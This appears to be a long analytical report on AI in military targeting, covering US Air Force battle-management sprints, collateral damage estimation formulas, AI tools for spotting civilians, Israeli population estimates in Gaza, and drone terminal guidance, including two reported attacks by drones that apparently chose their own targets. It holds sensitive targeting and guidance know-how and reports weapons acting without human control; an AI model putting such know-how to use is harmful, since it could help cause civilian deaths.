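The best-documented public trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which began in Las Vegas in 2025. In each sprint, programmers spend about two weeks building tools alongside the officers who direct air battles, and crews then try the tools in a simulated battle. Deb Henley, of the public affairs office of the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, wrote most of the official accounts.

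In the first sprint, in April 2025, four company teams and one military team worked with American and Canadian officers, according to Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). Their tools suggested which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for an object, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. The second sprint, in July, involved six companies and a military team and came closest to the assignment problem. Its task was to "match effectors", or pick the best available weapon for an identified target, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

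*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third sprint, which the same number of teams joined in September. American, Canadian and British operators tested tools that drafted whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. In May 2026 a larger experiment called MASH linked the three functions in sequence, as Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

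| Experiment | Speed | Quality | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Average decision time seven times shorter | Machine errors "on par" with human ones | Henley |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Accuracy on par with people; one tool 70% valid | U.S. Department of War |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable; people 48% | Henley |
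| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure | Henley |

Accounts of the second sprint differ widely on speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported this as a 400-fold gain in plans per second, although the time needed to produce a set of plans fell only 120-fold. Ohlund's lower figure may include time that people spent using the recommendations.

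These ratios don't measure how long it takes to check the plans. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as people took to write three plans themselves. The tools ranked their recommendations, so an officer could save time by reading only the first few, but the choice would then depend heavily on the ranking.

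### Plans that would not have worked

Some of the machine plans in the second sprint were unworkable. The general gave an example, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better. Consistent with his view, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, according to the official account.

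According to the same account, the software is about as accurate as people. That sounds more favourable than the general's remarks, but both can be true if people under time pressure also write many bad plans. In the third sprint, only 48 per cent of the human plans were workable, which suggests that they do.

The gap between 48 and 97 per cent is the most striking result of the series, but Ohlund qualified it heavily in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and allowed an hour for them. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. People and software received the same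 briefing of about 20 pages, but the developers of the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written passages for it beforehand.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. A fairer one would use the average tool or the best human crew, but the Air Force has published neither. The 97 per cent figure is also not evidence that developers have fixed the problem with clouds, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff added it by hand as airfield closures and delays, so a tool could score well and still propose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

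The Air Force scored the plans itself. Its public accounts omit the number of plans, the scoring criteria and whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. Ohlund said none of the six company tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

Practice may explain part of the gains in speed. In the first sprint, crews worked through similar scenarios, first without the tools and then with them. In MASH, a captain compared his team's five or six taskings with the one it had managed a week earlier, but by then the crews had rehearsed for days with the developers sitting behind them. The Air Force was still analysing the MASH data in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

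Each MASH simulation also combined three tools from different teams, so errors could pass from one tool to the next. If each tool were right 90 per cent of the time and none caught another's mistakes, only 73 per cent of final plans would be free of error.

### What the objective leaves out

A workable plan can still be bad because the software in all these methods optimizes for the objective its engineers wrote down, and the standard formula includes only the value of surviving targets.

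**Scarce stocks** enter the formula only as an upper limit on the number of weapons fired. A missile left in store has no value in the formula, so the best plan always fires everything that could do any further damage. In the example, the best use of one missile leaves a surviving value of 10, two leave 6.4 and three leave 4.0. The third missile therefore removes 2.4, and a commander who expects to need it more next week should keep it. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* makes the cost of the weapons a second objective and looks for plans whose surviving value can't be reduced further without spending more. Purchase price is a poor guide, though, if the factory needs two years to replace a missile. The evolutionary algorithm described above treats the number of weapons consumed in a similar way. Such methods give the commander a set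 of trade-offs, and somebody still has to choose among them.

Because the formula adds up targets one by one, it also gives full credit for destroying a radar whose neighbour can take over.

Escalation is harder to include in a target's value. A strike on a radar that also warns of nuclear attack might lead the enemy to widen the war, and the risk depends on how the enemy interprets the strike and on what else is hit that day. There is no tested way to express this risk as points to subtract from the target's value. Planners can instead put such targets off limits to the software or refer the decision to a higher authority.

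The formula's most serious gap is that it leaves out **civilian harm**. It treats a civilian lorry as a target worth nothing, so the only loss it counts from hitting one is the missile. When the radar was only 50 per cent likely to be real, the best plan still sent one missile at it. With these numbers, the formula would keep sending one until the probability fell below about 10 per cent, because a third missile on the depot adds so little. The duty to verify targets therefore has to be met first, by deciding which targets the software may consider at all.

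For targets that pass that test, engineers can subtract a penalty for predicted harm or forbid any weapon whose predicted harm exceeds a limit. Suppose each missile fired at the radar carries a penalty because of the houses next to it. With a penalty of 0.9 points, the best plan is still to fire two missiles at the radar and one at the depot. Raising the penalty to 1.0, an increase of one hundredth of the radar's value, moves the second missile to the depot and leaves only one landing near the houses. Proportionality does not specify how much military value justifies a given amount of harm, so any penalty reflects the judgement of whoever set it.

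The official accounts of the experiments include little detail about who sets the values. The briefing in the third sprint included the commander's intent, a broad statement of what the commander wants, and tables of the odds that each weapon would defeat a given target. A tool that ranks options by intent has to turn that statement into priorities, and an engineer may have chosen how. Ohlund said that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but should "package the options for the general". The general then chooses from a list already narrowed using values that someone else set.

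The latest sprint, which Henley describes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, changed the rules of engagement partway through and posed problems with no perfect answer. These conditions are closer to those of war, but they make plans harder to score, because two evaluators with different priorities could reasonably prefer different plans. The Air Force has not published what share of the plans from this sprint were workable.

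Officers can disagree about the targets' relative value and still approve the same plan. In the example without doubt or penalties, assigning two missiles to the radar and one to the depot is the best plan whenever the radar is worth between 1 and 6.25 times as much as the depot, so it suits both an officer who puts the ratio at two and one who puts it at five. Software could display that range beside each recommendation, together with the 60 per cent threshold for the radar's identity, so that an officer would know which numbers to question before approving the attack.

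## Estimating harm to civilians before a strike

Before an optimiser can subtract a penalty for the houses beside the radar, the staff must estimate the collateral damage from each missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method in detail. The Pentagon has since replaced that instruction, so some details may have changed. Defense Daily describes the current edition as classified.

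### From a hazard area to a casualty figure

The method consists of five questions. Has the staff positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon, or another way of using the same one, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties does the staff expect? And would that harm be excessive, or high enough that a more senior commander must decide?

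The Joint Chiefs note in a footnote to the first question that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The later questions do little to prevent that error. The record for the school at Minab listed it as a military facility, so an estimate based on that record would not have counted the pupils as civilians.

To answer the second question, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target. Its radius combines the distance at which the warhead could do unacceptable harm with the likely error in where it lands. The weapon may miss the coordinates, and the coordinates may be wrong, so the analyst calculates:

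total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

In an example with invented figures, the radar on its trailer is 30 metres from the houses. A delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres. If the warhead is dangerous out to 35 metres, the hazard area extends 45 metres and includes the houses. With a smaller warhead, dangerous out to 15 metres, the hazard area extends only 25 metres and excludes them. But if the staff knew the radar's position only to within 20 metres, the total error would be about 21 metres, and the hazard area for the same smaller warhead would extend about 36 metres and include the houses again.

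The analyst starts with one radius large enough for any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory, then works through up to four further analyses with tighter restrictions on the weapon. Once the hazard area contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. At the first three levels, a low estimate means that an unprotected person outside the area has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If 50 people stood just beyond the edge, the strike could seriously wound four or five of them without contradicting the estimate.

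If civilians are inside the area, the staff tries to shrink it. A warhead that buries itself before exploding sends out fewer fragments but throws up debris from the crater. One that explodes in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors. Most fragments fly forward, so the area at risk depends on the direction of approach, although for guided weapons the recommended direction is optional. The staff can also move the aim point or take account of a wall that shields nearby houses. The Joint Chiefs warn that such restrictions can make the mission more likely to fail and expose friendly forces to more danger.

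When none of this is enough, the analyst estimates casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The method gives people indoors a casualty factor of 1.0 if the inner half of the hazard area reaches the building and 0.25 if only the outer half does, with no values in between.

The analyst repeats the calculation for day, night and special events such as religious services. The staff then compares the results with a casualty limit in the rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs called the non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. If only the daytime figure exceeds the limit, the staff can restrict the attack to nighttime. If every figure exceeds it, the estimate is "high", and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it.

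Aircrew or a forward observer can make a quicker estimate, usually by voice, when a target may soon disappear. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method and say it can increase risk. A force that attacks thousands of mobile targets a day would presumably have to use the quicker estimate often.

### Twelve residents or forty people

The result depends heavily on how many people are in the building. Suppose a house has 2,400 square feet of floor space and 12 registered residents, or 5 per 1,000 square feet. The hazard area covers half the house and comes close enough for a casualty factor of 1.0. The estimate is:

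(1,200 ÷ 1,000) × 5 × 1.0 = 6

Half of the people in the house would be casualties. If neighbours have moved in and 40 people are sheltering there, the same calculation gives 20 casualties. With a limit of 10, a local commander could approve the strike based on the register, but with a correct count, the decision would go to Washington.

Modelling the weapon more precisely would make much less difference. If the hazard area covered 60 per cent of the house instead of 50, the estimate based on the register would rise only from 6 to about 7.

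Analysts often do not know who is in a particular building, so they start from averages. US commands obtain tables of population density from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre in Tennessee. The laboratory's *Oak Ridge National Lab (ORNL)* reports that the tables give average occupancy by day, by night and during events for more than 50 types of building worldwide, along with a measure of confidence. The laboratory also uses neural networks to outline buildings in satellite images, in some areas at a resolution of half a metre, as a basis for its population maps.

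A more precise building outline improves the formula's estimate of floor area, but not its estimate of how many people are inside. The average occupancy for family homes could be right for a whole city and badly wrong for one house, particularly in a war where people have fled some streets and crowded into others.

Staff can replace the average with a figure based on "pattern of life", meaning observations of when people come and go. The Joint Chiefs consider that figure valid only as long as the staff keeps the information current. An earlier edition of their instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), also required imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested the area had changed. The longer period is risky because staff who have not looked at a place for months are unlikely to have seen signs of change. Even an image within the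 90-day limit cannot show families who arrived after it was taken.

### What the method excludes

The Joint Chiefs state that the method assumes weapons will work as designed, so the estimate does not cover a missile whose guidance system fails. Even a working weapon may land outside the delivery error, which is the radius within which 90 per cent of weapons should land.

The method also omits people whose presence the staff cannot predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. Analysts should include a crowd at a football match if they know about the match, but a family walking past the radar would not appear in the total unless somebody saw them in time.

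The American method also excludes secondary explosions, because nobody can predict them consistently. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* recounts a 2015 Dutch operation in Iraq, in which air strikes on a car-bomb factory ignited a nearby munitions depot. The explosion killed at least 70 civilians and wounded hundreds. Under the American method, an estimate for such a strike would include harm from the bombs but not from the depot's explosion.

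The casualty formula counts only people inside the hazard area, so it leaves out the later effects of lost water or electricity, although the list of exclusions does not mention these losses. The instruction protects major civilian power lines, but if a strike cannot avoid damaging one and threatens nothing else, the estimate is still "low". A hospital ten kilometres away could lose its electricity without adding to the casualty estimate. Specialists separately estimate some wider hazards, including chemical clouds and floods from damaged dams.

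The Joint Chiefs stress that nobody should present the result as a precise casualty count. An officer can easily forget that warning when a screen shows only "6" beside a weapon. If it showed "6, or 20 if the house is a shelter", the officer would know to check whether the house is a shelter before approving the attack.

### Software that looks for civilians

AI could help most in finding out whether the house is a shelter, since the evidence may already be in a report that nobody on the staff has read. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration in Washington of Target Workbench, a Palantir program that the US Air Force uses. One function searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the no-strike list, and the customer can add other data.

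Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. Much of this material is documents, videos and social media posts, and there is more than staff can review during a fast operation. AI tools scan it for signs of civilians, and an officer accepts or rejects each sign they find. An aid agency's note that families had moved into a house could raise the estimate from 12 to 40 before the attack.

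The customer also chooses the search radius, the sources and the number of checks, so a narrow search of old lists could miss a shelter that a wider search would find. Finding no signs of civilians is weak evidence that a building is empty, because people sheltering from air strikes may have no phone signal or may have good reasons not to post their location.

Software can compare weapons by repeating the hazard calculation for many warheads, directions and aim points. This does not require AI, and the 2009 instruction already listed two authorised programs for collateral damage estimation. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, sees a more ambitious use in modelling how weapons would damage essential infrastructure, taking local building materials into account. Such models could begin to cover the loss of water and power, which the casualty formula omits.

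Spink thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian casualties, provided that people remain accountable. She also sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to understand who lives around a target.

David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, also welcomes the tools. He recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, partly because the rules for some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Better information could give commanders that assurance sooner. The same tool might therefore stop some strikes and allow others that a cautious commander would have refused without it.

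Deptula doubts that the tools would be useful in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and enemy leaders in deep bunkers away from civilians. But a defence official who spoke to the magazine anonymously said that relying on speed creates a much higher risk for civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up to help the armed forces avoid harming civilians, has developed two tools of its own. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes them, drawing on an unreleased report by the Center. One, built with the help of Maven, gives commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment, and a defence official said it provided a "better layer of protection". The other is a prototype assistant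 that searches the Center's data on the Army's AI platform. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent. That would reduce a ten-hour task to 18 minutes, but the Center's figure does not measure whether the assessments were correct.

Like the claims for Maven, these accounts include no comparison of civilian casualties with and without the software. A fair test would take a set of strikes, predict the harm with and without the software, and compare both predictions with later casualty counts. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the American method in this way. Commanders hold back without good reason when the method overestimates harm, and they approve strikes that kill more people than they expected when it underestimates harm. In 2025 the Pentagon stopped work on a data platform that could have helped with such comparisons.

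### Estimating from phones in Gaza

Phone data can show how people have moved during a war, but a figure for a district may be inaccurate for a single house. The Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 said that software also estimated how many civilians were in a home. They said it took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that the army believed had left. If the army believed half had left, a house of ten was counted as five. The officers said staff had watched homes to check the figure in earlier operations but no longer did so. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that such estimates often relied on phone use across a wider area.

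Such a model can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly and still miscount the people in a targeted building. Suppose 100 houses held ten people each before the war, and half of the 1,000 residents have left. The software assigns five people to every house, which gives the correct total of 500. But 400 of them may have gathered in ten houses, 40 to a house. If a strike on one of those houses killed or injured half the occupants, there would be 20 casualties, but the software would have predicted two or three. If a power cut had also disconnected half of the remaining phones, a model that relied on them would have predicted only one or two.

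The error matters even under a high casualty limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation reporting that Israel raised its limit from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. A prediction of three is well below that limit, so staff could approve a strike that would kill or injure 20 people without having decided to accept that many.

The Israeli military told +972 that it assesses the expected harm for each target individually, using a variety of methods and intelligence to make the estimate as accurate as possible. It has also said that human analysts make the final decisions on targets and that those decisions comply with the law. Its reply to +972 does not rule out using a neighbourhood average as one of the methods. The dispute is mainly about how often staff relied on that average alone, and Israel does not appear to have published records that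 would settle it.

### Why a casualty number cannot settle proportionality

Proportionality also depends on the expected military advantage, which the casualty formula leaves out. Six expected casualties might not be excessive if destroying the radar would protect many aircraft, but they could be if a neighbouring radar would take over within the hour.

Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine an example from Afghanistan in 2010. He was flying one of two F-16s above an Army convoy when enemy fighters fired on the convoy from several buildings in a town. He believed bombing the buildings would have been lawful, but it would also have destroyed nearby structures. The enemy fire did not seem to be killing anyone, so he and his wingman held back. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Their decision depended on the danger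 to the convoy and what other help was coming, as well as on the civilians in the town.

A casualty limit determines who may approve a strike, but officers can come to treat it as permission. Under the 2015 instruction, any estimate at or below the limit was labelled "low". With a limit of ten, a strike expected to cause nine civilian casualties would have that label whether the target was a missile battery or a single lorry. Twenty such strikes could be expected to cause 180 civilian casualties without any referral to a higher authority. An optimiser that took the limit as its only constraint on civilian harm would not favour a strike expected to cause no casualties over one expected to cause nine.

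A limit can also discourage further checks. If the estimate is six civilian deaths and the limit is ten, another day of watching the house could delay the strike or reveal that more people are inside, but it could not make approval any easier.

US doctrine dropped the cutoff value in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the outlet that such a number is critical because it makes commanders discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated with data from strikes. Holewinski's argument is strongest before a campaign, when leaders set the rules, but once strikes begin, the number may discourage discussion of individual strikes.

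### The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff

Commanders need software that estimates how many people are in a building, but they also need people who can question the estimate. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes specialists who watched people going in and out of buildings to tell a headquarters from a school, and who considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough. The teams also helped compile no-strike lists, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

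After a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan in 2022, and the Pentagon established the Center the following year. It also placed specialists in regional commands. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* puts the programme's annual cost at around $80 million before the cuts, including $7 million for the Center.

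Early in 2025, Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, asked senior commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington, and eliminating the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut to preserve as much as they could, and two declined all three options because they wanted to keep the full programme. Central Command warned that reducing the work would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, but the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. Hegseth then cut far more than 65 per cent of the staff.

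| Part of the programme | Staff before | Staff after | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | ProPublica |
| Whole programme | More than 150 | About two dozen | Fadel and Bowman |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | ProPublica |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |

The sources disagree about the original numbers but agree closely on how many remained. Some work may have continued outside these posts, since NPR reports that commands were paying for analysts from their own budgets. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists but had only one when the war with Iran began. Senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike on Minab. The connection is plausible, but no public evidence shows that a larger team would have examined that building.

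The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) found that the programme made progress until early 2025, after which officials shut down parts of it although Hegseth had announced no decision, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, according to Army Times (2026). The inspector general concluded that the cuts had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately in conflict zones. The Center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that even this report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

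The AI assistant could make up for some of the lost labour. If the 97 per cent saving held in general, nine people could write as many assessments as 300 did before. But the assistant works from existing data, and somebody still has to watch a house at night or find a witness to learn how many people sleep there. The remaining staff would also have to check what the assistant wrote.

In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring the programme to 70 full-time posts, with teams in all the regional commands. ProPublica describes this as a partial revival. It would increase the staff from two dozen people but leave it about 65 per cent below its original size, the same cut that nine commanders had accepted as the least bad option a year earlier. Hegseth had not approved the proposal by 31 August, according to Fadel and Bowman.

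The Pentagon says it considers civilian protection in all phases of planning and remains committed to its responsibilities. In September, however, it sent no delegation when an international group on civilian harm, which the United States had co-founded with the Netherlands, met at NATO headquarters. A month later, Central Command held its own symposium on the subject in Florida. The Straits Times reports that some foreign allies attended.

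## Autonomy in the last stage of an attack

An estimate of the harm to the houses beside the radar starts to go out of date as soon as the staff finishes it. If a family walks up to the trailer after launch, the pilot watching the weapon's video is the last person who could notice. Onboard software increasingly handles terminal guidance, the final steering before impact, and the pilot may lose the video before the weapon arrives.

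### From designation to impact

Suppose the force attacks the radar with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its camera. The pilot spots the trailer from a kilometre away and marks it on the screen. In each new video frame, a tracking program then searches near the object's last position for the best match to a stored picture of it, and steers the drone towards that match. The trailer looks larger as the drone approaches, so the program keeps updating the stored picture.

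The software follows a patch of pixels and doesn't need to recognise a radar, so a pilot can mark a shape under a camouflage net that a recognition model would have missed. But if a lorry drives in front of the trailer, the program may add part of the lorry to its stored picture and follow the lorry instead.

The radio link may also fail, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a building. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the drone should then continue, climb away or crash somewhere harmless. Much of the military value of terminal guidance comes from letting the drone continue. Euromaidan Press' *“We try anything that can kill more Russians.” New Ukraine AI drones* reports that Ukrainian systems can fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres by themselves, which takes about 4 to 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The pilot can turn the drone away for most of that time while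 the link holds, but not after it fails, even if the pilot has seen the family.

### Holding, finding again and searching

A drone that **holds a lock** attacks an object that a person has chosen and marked. The software only guides the drone to it.

Finding a target again after losing sight of it is less certain. If smoke hides a vehicle that can move at 10 metres a second, the vehicle could be anywhere within 20 metres of its last known position after two seconds. After 30 seconds, it could be anywhere within 300 metres, an area 225 times as large. The software has a picture of the original vehicle, but another of the same model may match the picture equally well. A designer can limit the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle by making the drone abandon the attack if it loses sight of the target for too long.

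When a drone searches an area for a type of target, such as radars, a person has decided that it may attack anything there that its software labels "radar", but nobody has chosen the particular object.

| What the software does | What a person has chosen | What the software settles | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a lock | One particular object | How to reach it | Shortly before impact, or when the link fails |
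| Finds a lost target again | One particular object | Whether a new match is the same object | The same; with a working link, a pilot can also reject the match |
| Searches an area | A type of object and a place | Which object to attack | Before launch, if the drone has no link |

Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that searches for its own target is clearly an autonomous weapon, because its software selects the target. A drone that stays locked on a target an operator chose may fly its last kilometre with nobody in control and still fall outside the definition. Press reports often call both "autonomous", which makes it hard to tell whether the software or a person selected the target.

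Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry on drone warfare, said in June 2026 that Chinese-made cameras on Russian drones could already find a target and keep it in view, which he no longer considered unusual. He thought software that chooses a target and decides to attack was still in early combat testing on both sides (tportal, *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*).

### Why jamming favours onboard software

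Jamming a drone's radio link is often easier than shooting the drone down. According to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, both sides in Ukraine responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Countermeasures to the cables are now in development, and both armies are turning to software that needs no link. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explained that engineers often add this software as a separate module with a camera and a chip. FPV drones have grown from seven inches in 2022 to 13 inches, partly to carry such equipment.

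The best-known figures on the software's performance come from Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In her CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, she writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the report as describing a three- or fourfold improvement, which matches a starting point of 20 per cent, but the midpoints of her two ranges give a fivefold one. She also cautions that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. A drone that lands 20 metres from the radar trailer might therefore count as a success even if it is only ten metres from the houses.

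Much of the gain may come from replacing the link rather than from better aim. Suppose jamming leaves the pilot with a working link in only a quarter of attacks, and the pilot hits the target in 60 per cent of those. The overall success rate is:

0.25 × 0.60 = 15 per cent

If jamming cuts a pilot's hit rate to 15 per cent, software that hits 75 per cent of the time without a link would be five times as successful. Without jamming, the pilot would already hit 60 per cent of the time, and the same software would improve on that by only a quarter. A figure from a heavily jammed front would therefore overstate what the software adds where there is less jamming.

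Better guidance could also spare bystanders, because fewer weapons would miss and land elsewhere. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, a force misses nearly six times for every hit, compared with once for every three hits at 75 per cent. But this benefit depends on the person having marked the right object.

Bondar also writes that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and that average recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to a kilometre. She adds that the models need constant updates from the battlefield as the enemy improves its evasion. Her claim about camouflage is hard to accept as a general rule, given how badly Maven's models did when snow changed the background. It is more plausible for a sensor that detects heat under a net, or for a model trained on that particular kind of camouflage. A pilot who has found a hidden vehicle can mark it for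 the drone, but a drone that searches alone has to recognise the vehicle itself.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Two reports published in 2026 describe attacks in which software apparently chose the target. The first appeared in New Scientist on 10 June. Its headline, reproduced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), stated the claim as fact. The report's main source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He was speaking at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy in London.

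Kokhanovskyy said the test took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised. Operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

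Nobody had recorded the attacks, but piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian account, says the Ukrainians attributed the deaths to the ten drones because the scene resembled those left by ordinary drone attacks. This resemblance is weak evidence of which weapon was responsible, because piloted drones and artillery also kill people on that front line. Even if the attribution is correct, it accounts for perhaps three of the ten drones.

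HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test himself. *Potrjeno* reports that the drones were not his company's. Both could be true if he provided only software or components. *Potrjeno* also says the drones carried no video cameras, which probably confuses a camera with a video link, since software needs some sensor to find a soldier. The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy said the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023, nearly three years before he spoke.

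His motives are mixed. As a drone maker, he benefits if buyers believe the technology works, and he said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax its rules. But Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, so he was describing something the rules forbid. Officials at the event defended the ban partly because human operators reduce the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops. An officer from a drone regiment that took no part in the test said his unit always keeps an operator involved.

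Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. A single test of this kind would not contradict that statement. Later retellings have made the test look more recent than it was. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives the date of the report but not of the test, so a reader could easily conclude that the attack happened in 2026.

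### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence for the second case, which the New York Times reported on 24 August 2026. On 6 July, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why Ukrainian investigators concluded that no person was steering the drone. It was one of about six flying together, and none of them emitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on a module was unencrypted. Experts said it included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which objects the software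 had learned to attack.

A missing antenna does not by itself prove that software chose a target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates. The code is much stronger evidence, but the public description of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the case for that drone's autonomy rests on the investigators' word and its resemblance to other drones.

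Bondar said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) keeps some of that caution by attributing the conclusion to experts. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports her judgement without the condition.

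According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software then searched this very small area for a particular object, probably a propane tank. People had already made the most important decision, to attack a place where civilians buy fuel. The Insider reports that the drone failed to fly around a neighbouring building and exploded short of its target. If so, the immediate cause of the deaths was apparently a failure in how the software flew the drone, not in how it recognised the target. A pilot might also have hit the building, but with a working link could have seen people and turned away.

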